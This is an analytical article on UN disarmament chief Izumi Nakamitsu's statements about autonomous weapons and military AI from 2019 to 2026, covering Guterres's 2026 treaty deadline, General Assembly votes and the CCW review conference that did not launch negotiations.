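In the press summary, Nakamitsu's October 2022 request for an "effective international instrument" had no deadline and did not specify whether the instrument would be legally binding. In July 2023, Guterres recommended in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief on international security, that states conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

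This was more detailed than the ban he had been calling for since 2018. It was also more moderate, because some autonomous weapons could stay in use under rules. The ban would apply only to weapons that both operated without human control and could not comply with the law. A government could argue that a weapon outside human control should be regulated rather than banned if it was accurate enough to comply with the law.

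On 5 October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, issued a joint appeal with the same deadline, asking world leaders to open negotiations and finish them by 2026. They wanted a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and described the autonomous targeting of people by machines as a moral line that states must not cross. For other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long forces could use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

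### The statements of October 2023 and October 2024

Nakamitsu had addressed the First Committee on 2 October, three days before the appeal, so she could not have cited it. She could have repeated the call from July, but UNODA's *High Representative for Disarmament Affairs’ opening remarks* (2023) gives the date of her speech without its wording, so it does not show whether she did.

Her 2024 speech is just as hard to assess. In 2025 she said she was addressing delegates for the ninth time, which confirms that she spoke in both 2023 and 2024. She also recalled suggesting a Disarmament Youth Forum in 2024, but did not mention what she had said that year about autonomous weapons or military AI. It is therefore unclear how she treated the deadline in its first two years. If a later speech omits it, she may have dropped it or may never have included it.

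### What the General Assembly voted for

Supporters of a treaty had also begun taking the subject to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and its first on AI in the military domain a year later.

| Adopted | Resolution | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 78/241, autonomous weapons | Affirmed that international law applies and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
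| December 2024 | 79/62, autonomous weapons | Called consultations in New York for 2025 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2024 | 79/239, military AI | Affirmed that international law applies and asked the Secretary-General to report | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 80/57, autonomous weapons | Urged the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 |

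According to Stop Killer Robots, 163 states supported the autumn 2026 resolution. The majority has been large and steady, but these were not votes on a treaty. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) describes the 2023 resolution as confirming that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war. A government can accept that and still oppose any new law. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but both it and Russia voted against the one in 2025, so the small group of opponents now included two of the states most able to build the weapons.

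The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW, and could cover ethics, human rights and security as well as humanitarian law. They could not adopt a text.

Some governments objected to having a second forum. India and Russia, which both voted against the 2023 resolution, argued that the CCW was the proper place for the subject and that a parallel process would weaken it. This argument has some merit, because a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Supporters replied that the CCW excluded many governments and let a single one block the rest. They also had precedents in the treaties on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after failing to get bans within it. These precedents had become less encouraging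 by October 2025, when Nakamitsu told the committee that both treaties were "under serious pressure".

States also disagreed about whether a treaty was necessary. The Pentagon said around the time of the consultations that it was not convinced existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, later replied in effect that machines could not assess context as humans could, or make the complex judgements that international law requires, Global Issues reports. If he is right, existing law may apply in full to weapons that cannot comply with it. Whether autonomous weapons would endanger civilians less depends on how well they perform, and the kind of treaty Guterres proposed would still permit those that forces could control and use lawfully.

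### The speech of 8 October 2025

In *Remarks to the Opening of the 80th Session of the First Committee* (as delivered), Nakamitsu (2025) warned delegates that she would be blunt, then called it "a difficult time for disarmament, international security, and the United Nations". She said that world military spending had reached $2.7 trillion in 2024 and that advances in technology, "particularly artificial intelligence", were far outpacing attempts to govern them.

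She then focused on nuclear weapons, military spending and emerging technologies. On technology, she said, "the distinct sense of urgency is unmistakeable". About 270 of her roughly 1,700 words were on technology. About 60 of those concerned autonomous weapons and human control, compared with about 100 in 2019.

Most of the passage described what was already happening. Parties to conflicts were using information and communications technologies in direct connection with the fighting. Recent wars had become "alarming testing grounds for AI applications" and had sped up the development and spread of armed drones, with "greater integration of autonomy" and much lower costs. In 2019, she had treated armed drones and autonomous weapons as separate problems with separate remedies. By 2025, she was describing drones as increasingly autonomous, but she did not call them autonomous weapons or propose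 any rule for them.

Her remark about AI applications extended beyond weapons. She said that existing frameworks often failed to manage the spread and misuse of technologies with both civilian and military uses, but she did not name the frameworks or say how states should improve them.

She did see evidence that progress was possible despite growing mistrust, because states had agreed by consensus to set up a permanent body on the security of information and communications technologies, due to start work in 2026. She also welcomed the year's discussions on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly and particularly in the CCW's expert group, which she hoped would produce "ambitious elements on concrete regulations".

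This was a modest request, because "elements" are the parts from which states might later build an instrument, and "regulations" need not be legally binding. She did not mention a treaty, a prohibition or the 2026 deadline, which was less than 15 months away.

She was firmer about human control, saying that states must preserve "human judgment and control" when they use force. She may have paired the two nouns deliberately. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many supporters of a treaty ask for "meaningful human control", so her wording included the term each side prefers. She ended the passage by citing Guterres, but only for his general view that technology must serve humanity.

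In *Tech Won't Save Us*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2025) reports that during that month's debates on high-tech weapons, most states pleaded above all for an end to wars being fought with existing weapons.

### Why she may have left out the deadline

Nakamitsu did not explain the omission, so any reason for it is an inference. The word "elements" is the best clue. In November 2023, the CCW's members had told the expert group to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, without deciding its legal nature in advance. The group was to report to the 2026 review conference. She was asking for an ambitious version of the task states had already assigned, much as she had in 2017, when she asked for formal talks they had already agreed to hold.

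The mandate explains Nakamitsu's wording better than it explains her silence, because it limited what the group could decide but did not stop UN officials from recommending a treaty. In November 2026, when states still disagreed about whether any instrument should be binding, Guterres urged them in a video message to the review conference to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues.

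Diplomatic caution could explain the difference between them. Her office organises the CCW's discussions and needs the cooperation of governments on both sides. Demanding a treaty while the group was still drafting might have made the office look partisan. But it had the same duties in 2019, when she called for a prohibition, so if caution was the reason, she had become more cautious since then.

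Money may also have played a part. Much of the 2025 speech was about the UN's financial crisis. She said that the Secretariat could not deliver "the same for less" and asked states to review any new mandate "in light of available resources and capacities". Calling for treaty negotiations in the same speech would have been awkward, particularly if they needed a new forum. The crisis did constrain her office, but she did not link it to autonomous weapons, and the CCW's review conference was going to take place anyway.

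The mandate together with caution seems the most likely reason she left out the words "by 2026". She told delegates that she would omit some issues "in the interest of time", but that is a weaker explanation because she did discuss autonomous weapons, and including the date would have added almost no time. There is no good evidence that she had changed her mind about a treaty, and Guterres had not withdrawn his call for one.

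### Her remarks on military AI, 16 October 2025

Eight days later, while the committee's general debate continued, Nakamitsu spoke at a side event for the first report of an international commission on the responsible use of military AI. The commission had been launched at a summit in 2023. In Nakamitsu (2025), *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, she recalled that AI was still "relatively new to many States" at that time. She said that 98 speakers had raised disarmament and international security in the General Assembly's debate in September 2025, and that many of them had mentioned AI.

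These remarks included much of what the opening statement had left out. She praised the report's "critical guardrails" and "red lines", among them "prohibiting the use of AI to autonomously select and engage targets". As she summarised it, that prohibition would cover every autonomous weapon, whereas Guterres had proposed banning only some.

She also "took particular note" of the commission's call for a legally binding instrument to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. She was therefore willing to say "legally-binding" in public that month, though taking note of a proposal is not the same as endorsing it. She was more direct about the danger, and wanted governments to raise the possible convergence of AI and nuclear weapons in "every available forum", from the General Assembly to the reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas on autonomous weapons she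 had singled out one forum, the CCW.

For military AI in general, she supported a permanent dialogue open to all states, which Guterres had also recommended in his report on the subject. She drew attention to three other ideas:

- The commission wanted developers and armed forces to build legal and ethical checks into an AI system throughout its life, from design to use. She thought diplomats should pay more attention to this approach.
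- Guterres asked states to assess how AI would affect existing disarmament agreements, including those on chemical, biological and conventional weapons.
- He also wanted them to examine the blurred line between civilian AI and its military applications.

A dialogue would not be binding, and some of these ideas are closer to good management than to arms control. But they apply to systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover, such as decision-support software. Nakamitsu had warned about military AI in her opening statement without proposing anything specific, while at the side event she had a report to discuss and an audience that had come to hear about the subject.

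### The opening of the 2026 session

The next general debate began on 6 October 2026. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, told delegates that world military spending had approached $3 trillion in 2025. Nakamitsu was still High Representative and by custom would have given the opening statement, but the article does not mention her, so it does not confirm that she spoke or show what she said.

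Her closest known remarks come from 23 September, at a New York forum whose sponsors included six governments and the Red Cross. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the event, quotes her in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). She said the report that the expert group had just adopted was "not the ceiling, it is the floor", and that states now had to "come up with an instrument that will actually regulate". She added that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

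This was much stronger than her speech of October 2025. She asked for an instrument, having earlier hoped for elements of one, and she wanted it to change what states could do. The quotation still doesn't include the words "legally binding" or "negotiate". Other speakers were more explicit. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that the review conference "must now decide to begin negotiations". The institute wanted a treaty and would have had good reason to quote Nakamitsu if she had said the same, but it printed only a few of her sentences.

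By then the expert group had agreed by consensus on a text with elements for a future instrument, which was roughly what she had hoped for a year earlier. According to the institute, more than 70 states had signed joint statements that month saying they were willing to start negotiating a binding instrument in November. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, addressed the main worry of the states that were not willing. He wanted rules that preserved human control while assuring governments that restraint would not harm "their legitimate security interests".

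By now, a government's support for human control was a poor predictor of what it would accept. On 8 October, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo told the First Committee that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control", according to China Daily. This wording was nearly as strong as Nakamitsu's the year before, but it committed China to very little. Sun also asked for "differentiated regulation" and a balance between security rules and technological development. China had abstained on the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025.

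### The review conference and the missed deadline

Outside the committee, the campaign for the deadline continued. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross again called for urgent rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) carried the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". On 13 November, three days before the conference opened, Türk called for a treaty banning weapons that target people, by design or in practice, and weapons that their users could not fully understand, predict, explain and control.

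Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference launch negotiations, but they failed. ABC News reports that states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to Russia. ABC News says that activists also blamed the United States, and that both countries wanted more freedom to develop the weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," a complaint Nakamitsu had been making since 2017.

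Guterres's deadline has therefore passed without a treaty. In 2023 he asked states to conclude an instrument by 2026, but ABC News describes the deadline as one for launching negotiations, which would be easier to meet. States missed that deadline too, unless the word "elaborate" in the conference's text counts as negotiating. The conference had removed the word "negotiate" from that text.

Nakamitsu's description of the result as a "significant achievement" is easier to defend when the result is compared with the expert group's previous mandate. Since 2023, the group had been allowed only to consider and formulate elements of an instrument. It can now work on the instrument itself, starting from an agreed text. But the members still haven't decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any one of them can block a binding one.
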